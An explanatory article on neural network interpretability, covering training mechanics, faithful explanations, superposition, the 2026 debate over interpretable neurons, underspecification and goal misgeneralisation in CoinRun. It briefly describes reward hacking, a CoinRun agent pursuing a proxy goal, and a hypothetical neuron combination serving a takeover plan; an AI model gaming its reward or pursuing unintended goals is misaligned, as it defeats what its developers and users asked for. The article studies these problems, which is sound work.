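# Explaining neural network decisions, and the limits of controlling networks through objectives and constraints

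## What training specifies and what a trained network contains

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes an input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a passage of text, and computes an output, such as a label, a credit score or the next word. Developers choose the network's structure, collect data and define a measure of success, and a computer then adjusts the numbers in many small steps. Networks made this way now help make decisions about people in medicine, commerce and law, and the same method produces the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

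The decisions of some older software were easier to explain. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s that diagnosed bloodstream infections, could list which of its rules had contributed to a diagnosis, because people had written the rules. A trained network has no such list. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." This is a problem for people who want to know what produced a decision that affects them, and for developers who want a different kind of decision but can change only the things they specify.

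### Layers, weights and activations

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, usually with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A layer is a group of neurons that take the same inputs, and its outputs feed the next layer. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums, so extra layers would add nothing.

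Most current language models use an architecture called the transformer. One of its building blocks, as Barez and colleagues write it, is

W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the list of numbers the block receives, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants that training adjusts along with the weights. The block takes many weighted sums of h, sets the negative ones to zero, and takes weighted sums of what remains. Attention layers between the blocks carry information from one position in the text to another.

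A network's internals are its weights, its activations, and the computation they are part of. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same for every input once training ends. The activations are the numbers the network computes while producing a particular output, so they change with each new photograph or applicant.

Some of these activations track recognisable properties of the input. In an image-processing network, early layers may respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers to faces or whole objects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that such features emerge from the optimisation process without programmers coding them in.

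The developer can inspect all of this. But Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that although networks are software, fully specified in mathematics and code, their inner workings are still not understood. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, consider the most literal explanation possible, a printout of every weight and activation, and conclude that for all but trivial problems it is neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful. This is partly because there are so many values, and may also be because of superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap.

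### One step of training, by hand

A network with a single neuron and two weights could score loan applicants by their income and postcode, each represented by a number on a small scale. The weights start at 0.5 for income and 0.1 for postcode. For an applicant with an income figure of 1 and a postcode figure of 2, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. The ReLU leaves this unchanged, so the score is 0.7.

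The bank's records show that this applicant repaid the loan, so the target in the training data is 1. The error is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. Training reduces a single number called the loss, which is often the squared error, here 0.09.

For each weight, the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. For this network it equals 2 × error × input. Gradient descent subtracts from each weight its gradient multiplied by a setting called the learning rate, which is 0.05 here.

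| | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 2 |
| Weight before the step | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Gradient | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Weight after the step | 0.53 | 0.16 |

The new score is 0.53 × 1 + 0.16 × 2 = 0.85. The error has halved and the loss has fallen to 0.0225.

The postcode weight rose twice as much as the income weight only because the postcode figure was twice as large. The calculation does not include whether a postcode is an acceptable ground for refusing a loan. Even if the bank has a written policy against using postcodes, the policy has no effect on the update unless somebody turns it into a term of the loss, a limit on the network or a change in the data.

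In a network with many layers, the formula for each gradient is longer because a weight near the input affects the output only through the weights after it. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradients for every weight layer by layer, starting from the error at the output. It processes many examples at a time, in networks that Nguyen says have millions "if not trillions" of weights. The calculation still uses only the inputs, the current weights and a score for the output.

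### How developers train a language model

A language model starts with pre-training, in which it predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, in a very large body of text. For each position, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If training raises that probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the loss drops from about 1.39 to about 0.69. A model may need grammar, facts or arithmetic to predict well, but the loss measures only the probability it gave to the correct token.

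Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of instructions paired with good responses. They calculate the loss in almost the same way but on different text, so different kinds of continuation have a low loss.

Reinforcement learning scores the answers a model writes, rather than requiring them to match a given text, and makes high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score, or reward, usually comes from a second network trained to predict which answers human raters prefer. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. A reward can apply to a whole answer without showing which sentence deserved the credit.

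According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when people use the model, and less from model size alone. Post-training gives developers more influence over behaviour because they can use rewards to express preferences that no existing text demonstrates. That influence still applies only to outputs, unless developers include some measure of the network's internals in the reward.

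### Four kinds of mathematical boundary

A developer who claims to have built a requirement into a network mathematically can mean very different things. The lending network is small enough to illustrate them.

Of these, the training objective gives the weakest guarantee. Minimising the average loss brings scores close to the recorded outcomes, on average, over the examples in the data. That average can be low even if one applicant's score is terrible, and it guarantees nothing about applicants unlike any in the records.

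A penalty is an extra term added to the loss. Suppose the bank wants less use of postcodes and adds the square of the postcode weight. At the starting weight of 0.1, this term adds 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 to the gradient, changing it from −1.2 to −1.0. The step now raises the weight to 0.15 instead of 0.16, so the weight still increases even though the bank wanted to hold it down. A penalty sets how much extra loss the developer will accept to reduce the penalised quantity by a given amount. A larger multiplier on the penalty would increase the acceptable loss, but the penalty would still be a trade-off rather than a fixed limit.

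The bank could go further and fix the postcode weight at zero throughout training. A hard structural limit like this restricts which networks training can reach, so the postcode input cannot affect any applicant's score, whatever the data or loss. But the limit constrains only the form of the network, which may not capture what the bank cares about. If incomes differ between neighbourhoods, an applicant's income still carries some information about where they live.

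OpenAI applied such a limit to language models in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), forcing the vast majority of weights to zero in the hope that fewer connections would make the computation easier to follow. The accompanying paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), reports that the parts needed for a set of simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models at the same loss, but that such models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. The constraint fixed the number of connections, but the researchers still had to analyze the models to learn what the remaining connections computed, and OpenAI says that large parts of the computation are still uninterpreted.

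Barez and colleagues contrast structural limits of this kind with semantic ones, which force the computation to pass through concepts people chose beforehand. Semantic limits require the developer to know the right concepts in advance, and accuracy suffers if the chosen concepts omit something relevant.

Proving something about a finished network is a separate task. After its one training step, the lending network has weights of 0.53 on income and 0.16 on postcode. If postcode figures always lie between 0 and 2 and incomes are never negative, two applicants with the same income can differ in score by at most 0.16 × 2 = 0.32. This holds for every applicant within those limits, including those nobody has tested. The proof applies only to these weights and inputs, and another training step would change the weights and require a new proof.

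Such work is called formal verification, and Nguyen lists among its achievements certificates that small, bounded changes to an input cannot alter the output. He adds that the methods are hard to scale to modern architectures, or else work mostly where somebody can state precisely what counts as correct. The need for a precise statement would remain even with unlimited computing power, because a proof can only establish a formula that somebody has written down, such as "The postcode can move the score by no more than 0.32". The instruction "Judge each applicant on their ability to repay" is not a formula.

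### What people mean by "why did it decide that?"

Barez and colleagues define interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. This effort produces explanations, which are accounts of why a network produced some output or class of outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat interpretability and explainability as the same thing, whereas Nguyen uses interpretability to mean roughly comprehensibility and regards it as the basis for explanations.

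An applicant who asks why the lending network gave her 0.85 might be asking which inputs mattered. Income contributed 0.53 and the postcode 0.32. Sheh and Monteath call this kind of answer an "attribute identity" explanation. Researchers call the scores attributions, and for an image they often present them as a map that highlights the influential regions.

She might instead want to know what computation the network ran. This is nearly the same as the first request when the network has two weights, since it only multiplies and adds, but the two requests differ when it has many layers. A doctor can learn from a highlighted patch of an image that those pixels affected the diagnosis, but not whether the network detected a tumour there or a ruler next to it. Sheh and Monteath's closest category is "attribute use", but it is broader, because they also accept explanations inferred by sampling the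 network's decisions without looking inside it. To find the computation, researchers have to examine the activations and change them to see how the output responds. A small classifier called a probe can detect a concept in the activations, but this does not establish that the output depends on that concept.

Or she might be asking why the network came to work that way, which the weights alone can't explain. The postcode weight is 0.16 because a particular earlier borrower repaid and because of how the bank scaled its figures, but the finished network doesn't show either fact. Sheh and Monteath call an account that includes this history a "model" explanation, and found in 2018 that researchers had largely forgotten this kind of explanation. Their example is a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Those in charge would want to know which features caused the error, but also what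 in the training was responsible, since that may show where else the system will make the same mistake. Training-data attribution, one of the methods that Barez and colleagues survey, looks for the answer by tracing behaviour back to examples in the data, mostly without examining the computation in between. Studies of learning dynamics follow how internal mechanisms form during training.

An explanation that answers one of these requests well may not answer another. A bank's list of influential inputs does not show how the network combined them, and a complete account of the computation would not show that the training records were skewed.

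### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can also address the right question and be false. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. Suppose a second lending network has weights of 0.85 and 0. It gives the same applicant the same score of 0.85, but "your income decided it" is true of this network and false of the first one. The applicant cannot tell which network scored her from the score or from how sensible the explanation sounds. This problem matters in practice because different networks can easily satisfy the same objective, which is known as underspecification.

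Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation reflects how the model reasoned. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, since an implausible one would at least make the judge suspicious. How much faithfulness matters depends on the use. Sheh and Monteath think an understandable explanation may serve better than the true one when a household robot has surprised its owner, but they want the true one for forensic work and legal compliance.

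An explanation can help users without being faithful to the model, so asking them whether it helped does not establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because anyone who could recognise the correct explanation would already understand the model.

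Researchers instead test the consequences of an explanation. For example, they delete the words it identifies as decisive and check whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg set out the assumptions behind such tests without defending them. One is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models with identical outputs. The assumption is convenient for testing but probably wrong as a general claim about networks. Barez and colleagues observe that models with identical behaviour may carry out radically different computations, and a faithful method should then give different explanations.

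An explanation simpler than the network cannot be perfectly faithful, because it loses information and will be wrong on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use. Six years later, researchers still have no agreed way to measure that degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes a range of indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that research on fabricated answers often uses "faithful" in a different sense, for an output that sticks to what the user supplied. A summary can be faithful to its source document in that sense even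 if the model's account of how it wrote the summary is false.

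## Why a network's internal numbers are hard to read

A network's weights and its input are enough to reproduce its output exactly. But researchers lack a shorter description that would let them predict how the network will respond to new inputs, or change one behaviour without disturbing the rest. Several properties of trained networks make such a description hard to find. Researchers have argued publicly since October 2026 about one of these properties, the apparent mixing of unrelated concepts in single neurons.

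### Scale

GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons, according to *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times). Spending one minute on each would take about 5,120 hours, or roughly two and a half years of full-time work. The largest of Google's Gemma 3 models has about 1.3 million neurons, according to measurements in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published under the pseudonym inneratom-ai (2026).

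AI systems can now write the labels, so how many neurons get labeled depends partly on budget. But even a full set of labels would not show how the neurons work together. A lending network might have one neuron for income and another for a recent change of address. The labels would not show whether a new address lowers everyone's score or only the scores of people with low incomes. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and its computations can involve many more than two neurons.

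### Features spread over several neurons

A network can store a feature as a pattern across several neurons instead of in a single neuron, with each neuron taking part in several patterns. This is called a distributed representation.

A network with two internal numbers could represent "dog" as the pattern (0.6, 0.8) and "car" as (0.8, −0.6). If a photograph contains both, the patterns add up to (1.4, 0.2). A later layer can recover the dog by multiplying these two numbers by 0.6 and 0.8 and adding the results, which gives 0.84 + 0.16 = 1. It can recover the car by using 0.8 and −0.6 instead, which gives 1.12 − 0.12 = 1. The network loses no information because the two patterns are at right angles. But somebody who looks only at the first number sees 0.6 for a dog and 0.8 for a car, and could easily conclude that it has no clear meaning.

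Language models seem to spread facts across many neurons too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched off neurons to see which ones a remembered fact depended on, and they usually had to change many before the model got the fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still read the parts of the fact even though it was spread out.

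### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. It responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes such neurons as a roadblock to the first attempts to work out a network's computation piece by piece. A researcher who traces a decision back to the cat-and-car neuron doesn't know whether the network has detected a cat or a car, and has the same problem with every neuron that feeds into it.

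A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, which is the usual explanation. In the dog and car patterns above, both internal numbers respond to both concepts, even though two numbers are enough to represent two concepts without overlap. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case and two others, in which the network represents features nonlinearly or composes its representations without using separate features. Finding a polysemantic neuron is therefore not enough to show that a network has more features to represent than neurons.

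### Components that compensate for one another

Researchers often test whether a component matters by removing it, usually by setting its activation to zero, and checking whether the output changes. This test can miss a component that matters if another component compensates for its removal.

Suppose a network's output is the sum of a main component, which produces m = 1, and a backup, which computes ReLU(1 − m). The backup normally produces ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, so the output is 1. If a researcher removes the main component, m drops to 0, the backup produces 1, and the output is still 1. The researcher would conclude that the main component contributed nothing, although it normally produces the whole output. Removing only the backup also leaves the output at 1, and the output falls to 0 only when both are removed.

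When a component is removed from a network, other components may compensate for it, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. Researchers may therefore need to test components in pairs, and 1,000 components make 499,500 pairs. Self-repair also means that a developer who deletes the component behind an unwanted behaviour may find that the behaviour continues.

### No given unit of analysis

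Developers divide a network into layers and neurons, but these divisions need not match the steps of the computation. For example, one lending network might compute 3 for an applicant's income and 1 for her debts, then pass both numbers to a layer that subtracts the debts from the income to get a score of 2. Another might pass on the sum, 4, and the difference, 2, to a layer that ignores the sum and uses the difference as the score. The two networks give every applicant the same score, but no single number in the second network stands for income.

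The numbers that pass between the blocks of a transformer can be mixed this way because the surrounding weights can undo the mixing. Neurons are a more natural unit because the ReLU acts on each of them separately, so mixing two neurons before the ReLU changes the result. For example, ReLU(3) + ReLU(−1) is 3, but ReLU(3 − 1) is 2.

Even if neurons are the right unit, researchers have to decide how to define a neuron's meaning. They can look at the inputs that activate it or at what it adds to the output, and the two methods can give different answers. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, that pushes the model towards the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions look unrelated, and an automatically written description of what activates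 the neuron doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. So a neuron can respond to many unrelated inputs across a large body of text and still contribute one recognisable concept each time.

### Superposition

Superposition would explain both distributed features and polysemantic neurons as the result of limited space. Elhage and colleagues studied the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using artificial data and networks small enough to understand completely. One of these networks computes

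ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is a list of feature values, such as how strongly "dog" or "car" is present. The table of weights W compresses this list into fewer internal values. Wᵀ, the same table with its rows and columns swapped, expands those values back to the original length. The network then adds the constants in b and applies the ReLU. The network is trained to reproduce x as accurately as possible.

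A network with five features and two internal values has too few values to give each feature its own number, but it can give each one a direction in a plane. The directions are arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a pentagon. To read a feature back, the network measures how far the internal values point along that feature's arrow. For two arrows of length 1, this is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for a feature measured against itself, 0.309 for neighbours, and −0.809 for features two steps apart.

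If only feature 1 is active, the five readings before the constant is added are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. Features 2 and 5 appear slightly present even though they are absent. Adding a constant of −0.309 to every reading removes this interference. Feature 1 then reads 0.691, features 2 and 5 read exactly 0, and the ReLU turns the remaining negative readings into 0. The output shows the right feature, but at less than its true strength.

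If features 1 and 2 are both active, each adds 0.309 to the other's reading, which cancels the constant. Both then read 1, and the others read 0.

Features 1 and 3 are both active and two steps apart, so each subtracts 0.809 from the other's reading. Both readings are 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which the ReLU turns into 0 even though the features are active. Feature 2, which lies between them, is absent, but it receives 0.309 from each side, so its reading is 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309.

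| Active features | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last error happens because the arrows for features 1 and 3 add up to an arrow of length 0.618 that points in the same direction as feature 2's arrow. The internal values are therefore the same as if feature 2 alone were present at that strength. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an account for general readers, gives a similar example in which "dog" and "heart" together look like "apple".

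These mistakes add little to the average error if features are rarely present together. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, exactly one is present in about 4.8% of inputs, and exactly two non-neighbouring features are present in about 0.05%. The average squared error, summed over the five features, is about 0.0056. If the network instead stored two features perfectly and always output the average for the other three, the error would be about 0.030, roughly five times as large.

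The advantage disappears when features are common. If each is present half the time, the pentagon's error is about 1.47, compared with 0.75 for storing only two features. Minimizing error during training therefore favors overlapping features when they are rare and dropping some when they are common.

Superposition makes the two internal values hard to read because all five features affect both. A researcher who did not already know the five directions would have to find both the directions and their number. This is why much of the field turned from studying neurons to using sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to separate overlapping features.

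The toy model shows that superposition can happen and can reduce the loss, but it does not show that superposition causes the polysemantic neurons in large networks, which can also arise in other ways.

### Cammarata's challenge

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had drawn the wrong conclusion from its best-known examples, some of which he had helped find. His working hypothesis is that networks mostly group related things together, and that researchers can study their neurons directly without first separating overlapping features.

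Cammarata's main example is the cat-and-car neuron. After looking again at images that activated it, he concluded that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*). A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corners of pool tables. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this type, each detecting a pose that different objects share.

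The additional images are better evidence than the original pair, because almost any two objects have something in common. But the new description still leaves it ambiguous whether the network saw a cat. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share.

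He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the model's size and training data the same. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original network were easy to interpret, but he reports that 99–100% were in the retrained one. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as all cars, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If lack of space caused unrelated concepts to share neurons, the smaller networks should have contained more arbitrary mixtures of concepts.

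Cammarata also questions an example of superposition that he and other researchers presented in 2020. In that circuit, a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination. The features in the pentagon are useful only because Wᵀ reads them back, so an overlapping pattern that nothing reads would not store a feature in this sense.

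Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing starts responding to something related, and then to something related to that. The things it responds to can then look unrelated, even though each step makes sense. One neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

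He argues that other mixtures come from researchers' tools. He found a neuron in a large language model that responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses. When he decoded the addresses, he found words with "pr". If he is right, a researcher may call a neuron polysemantic only because nobody has found the common property yet. But a determined search might find a common property in almost any group of examples, so researchers need to test a proposed meaning on new inputs.

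### The rise from 1.7% to 90%

Much of the excitement about the essay came from comparing two percentages, though thezvi points out that the difference between them is not a like-for-like improvement. In 2023, Cammarata worked on an OpenAI project that found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He now estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, and each side is counted separately.

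The 2023 project used a more demanding test than asking whether a neuron has one main job. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, and a model then used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. The description scored well only if the predictions matched the real activations. A neuron can have one main job even if nobody can describe that job well enough to predict the neuron's activations.

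The models were different too. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that when Cammarata returned to that model with modern AI tools, he estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Comparing 1.7% with 70% keeps the model the same, but the second figure comes from both better tools and a different definition of success. Sample size is a smaller problem, since chance would usually move a result of 70% from 500 neurons by no more than about four percentage points in either direction.

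Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately can also change how many units seem to have a single job, without changing what researchers understand. If 100 neurons each have one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative, no neuron has a single job, but all 200 poles do.

Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on where researchers set the threshold. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds strongly to the ship and weakly to other voyages and steam engines, so counting the weak responses makes it look less specific. He considers a single score a rough guide, and says he included one because early readers wanted a number.

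### Replies and further tests

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely, and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. Whether the "do it yourself" neuron has one meaning depends on the definition. Its development can be described as one neuron generalising, but an activation today could still mean any of several things.

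Nanda also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could take part in a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Even if every neuron had an accurate label, a harmful computation could depend on a combination that nobody had examined.

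Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review. This does not directly contradict Cammarata's 90% figure, which is an estimate of how many neuron poles have one main job. A short label for a neuron does not explain the computations it takes part in. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier.

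Goodfire released the technical paper that Cammarata had promised on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so they did not repeat the audit behind the 90% figure. The model is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to only a few of the groups of neurons, called experts.

To test how many activations the model needed, researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero for each token. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that researchers can focus on the strong activations and still account for most of the model's ability to predict text. However, the loss is an average, so less common abilities could have been damaged more.

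Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier components activated each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped the results into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one with a far greater effect than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The tests of the descriptions address part of Nanda's complaint about loose definitions, because they require a description to predict something. A second model used the descriptions to distinguish text that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text rarely mentions a neuron's subject. In a harder test, a model used a neuron's description to simulate its strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones undid 73% of the recoverable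 damage caused by removing the neuron. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture much of what the neurons do when they respond strongly. However, it doesn't cover weak activations, and it comes from testing neurons individually rather than in the combinations that concern Nanda.

The low share of activations needed may also be less encouraging in larger models. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, a complete explanation of how that model chose one token could involve hundreds of thousands of them.

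The router may partly explain why neurons in mixture-of-experts models look simple. If an expert receives only certain tokens, its neurons will seem to respond to little else. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The check did not cover the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. As of 28 November, inneratom-ai was still planning a separate test of the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main function.

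## What a training objective leaves undecided

A training objective can leave undecided how a network works, which gives developers more reason to examine its internals. In underspecification, the objective is right, but many different networks satisfy it, and training can produce one that behaves badly in a new situation. In reward hacking, the objective differs from what people wanted, and the network scores well by doing something else. More training on the same data doesn't fix underspecification, because the loss is already about as low as it can go. The extra training can also make reward hacking worse.

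### Many networks with the same loss

Suppose that in the records used to train the lending network, every postcode figure is twice the income figure, and the correct score equals the income figure. The loss is zero whenever the income weight plus twice the postcode weight equals 1. A network with an income weight of 1 and a postcode weight of 0 uses only income, and a network with an income weight of 0 and a postcode weight of 0.5 uses only the postcode, but both score every applicant in the records correctly.

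The set of minimisers contains every setting of the weights θ for which the loss R(θ) is as low as possible. In this example the set is a line. Each training step changes the postcode weight by twice as much as the income weight, so the weights move in a fixed direction until they reach the line. The starting weights therefore determine where on the line training ends.

| Starting weights (income, postcode) | Final weights | Score for income 1, postcode 2 | Score for income 1, postcode 0 |
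|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0 | 0.92, 0.04 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.5, 0.1 | 0.56, 0.22 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |

The last applicant resembles nobody in the records, and the three networks' outputs for her differ widely. Developers usually check a network on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that they did not use in training. That check would not reveal the problem here, because the held-out applicants would have the same fixed relation between income and postcode as the applicants used in training.

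*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data. Its definition includes networks that come close to the minimum as well as those that reach it. This larger set is related to what statisticians call a Rashomon set.

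Underspecification differs from a fault in the data that every well-trained network would share. In one case of such a fault, doctors had drawn ink around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a network trained on the photographs relied strongly on the ink. The doctors may have known things that the images did not show. If so, a network needed the ink to get the best possible score on those photographs, and retraining it would produce the same defect. When the problem is underspecification, a network without the defect fits the data just as well, and retraining may or may not produce it.

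### Retraining with a different random seed

To test for this difference, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network many times, changing little except the random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights. They confirmed that the copies did almost equally well on held-out data, then gave them stress tests, which are inputs designed to check for a particular behaviour.

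Researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not clearly predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. The standard deviation was much smaller on some other tests, such as 0.3 points when the researchers changed the brightness. A larger classifier with far more training data was more accurate throughout, but the standard deviation across its copies was still 1.9 points on low-contrast images, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

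The language experiments bear more directly on decisions about people. The researchers pre-trained five copies of Google's language model BERT and fine-tuned each 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 networks agreed well with human judges, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The stress test compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", to measure how strongly each network associated an occupation with women. The correlation between those associations and the real share of women in each occupation was about 0.3 in some networks and 0.7 in others. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the same kind of correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

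More accurate networks were hardly more likely to use gender, so the training data did not determine whether a network learned the stereotype.

Another experiment used 15 networks that predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records. They differed in their seed and type of unit. The researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis, since both partly reflect hospital routine. Performance dropped and varied more between networks. Two networks that differed only in their seed each changed many decisions, but mostly different ones. A hospital's choice between these two networks would have affected which patients it raised the alarm for, or when.

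The evidence from medical images is weaker. Ten copies of an eye-disease classifier varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, but there were only 287 such images. Ten copies of a skin-disease classifier varied more within two skin types than overall. Chance could easily explain the difference for one type, and D'Amour and colleagues call the result for the other exploratory.

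The method probably understates the problem, because changing the seed produces only a small part of the set of good networks. Changing the learning rate or the data representation, for example, could produce others. These networks are also small by current standards. Repeating the experiment on the largest language models would mean paying for the most expensive part of their development dozens of times, so developers rarely see the other models that the same procedure could have produced.

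### The agent that ran past the coin

Underspecification is easier to see in a system that acts, because the system can appear to pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

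The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent remains capable in a new setting but appears to optimise a different reward from the one used in training. The reward was correct, but going to the coin and going to the end had earned the same amount in every training level, so the reward could not determine which of the two the agent learned.

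A raw success rate can hide this. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent in the same way on 100,000 levels, and in testing the agent reached the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline agent reached it in 55.50%. An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident, and the small advantage over the baseline may come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

The agent's behaviour fits the description "go to the end", but it also fits others, such as "go to the wall". To distinguish between these, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. It kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The agent also had a critic, a component that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. So two parts of the trained system had learned different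 substitutes for the coin that the reward had not specified.

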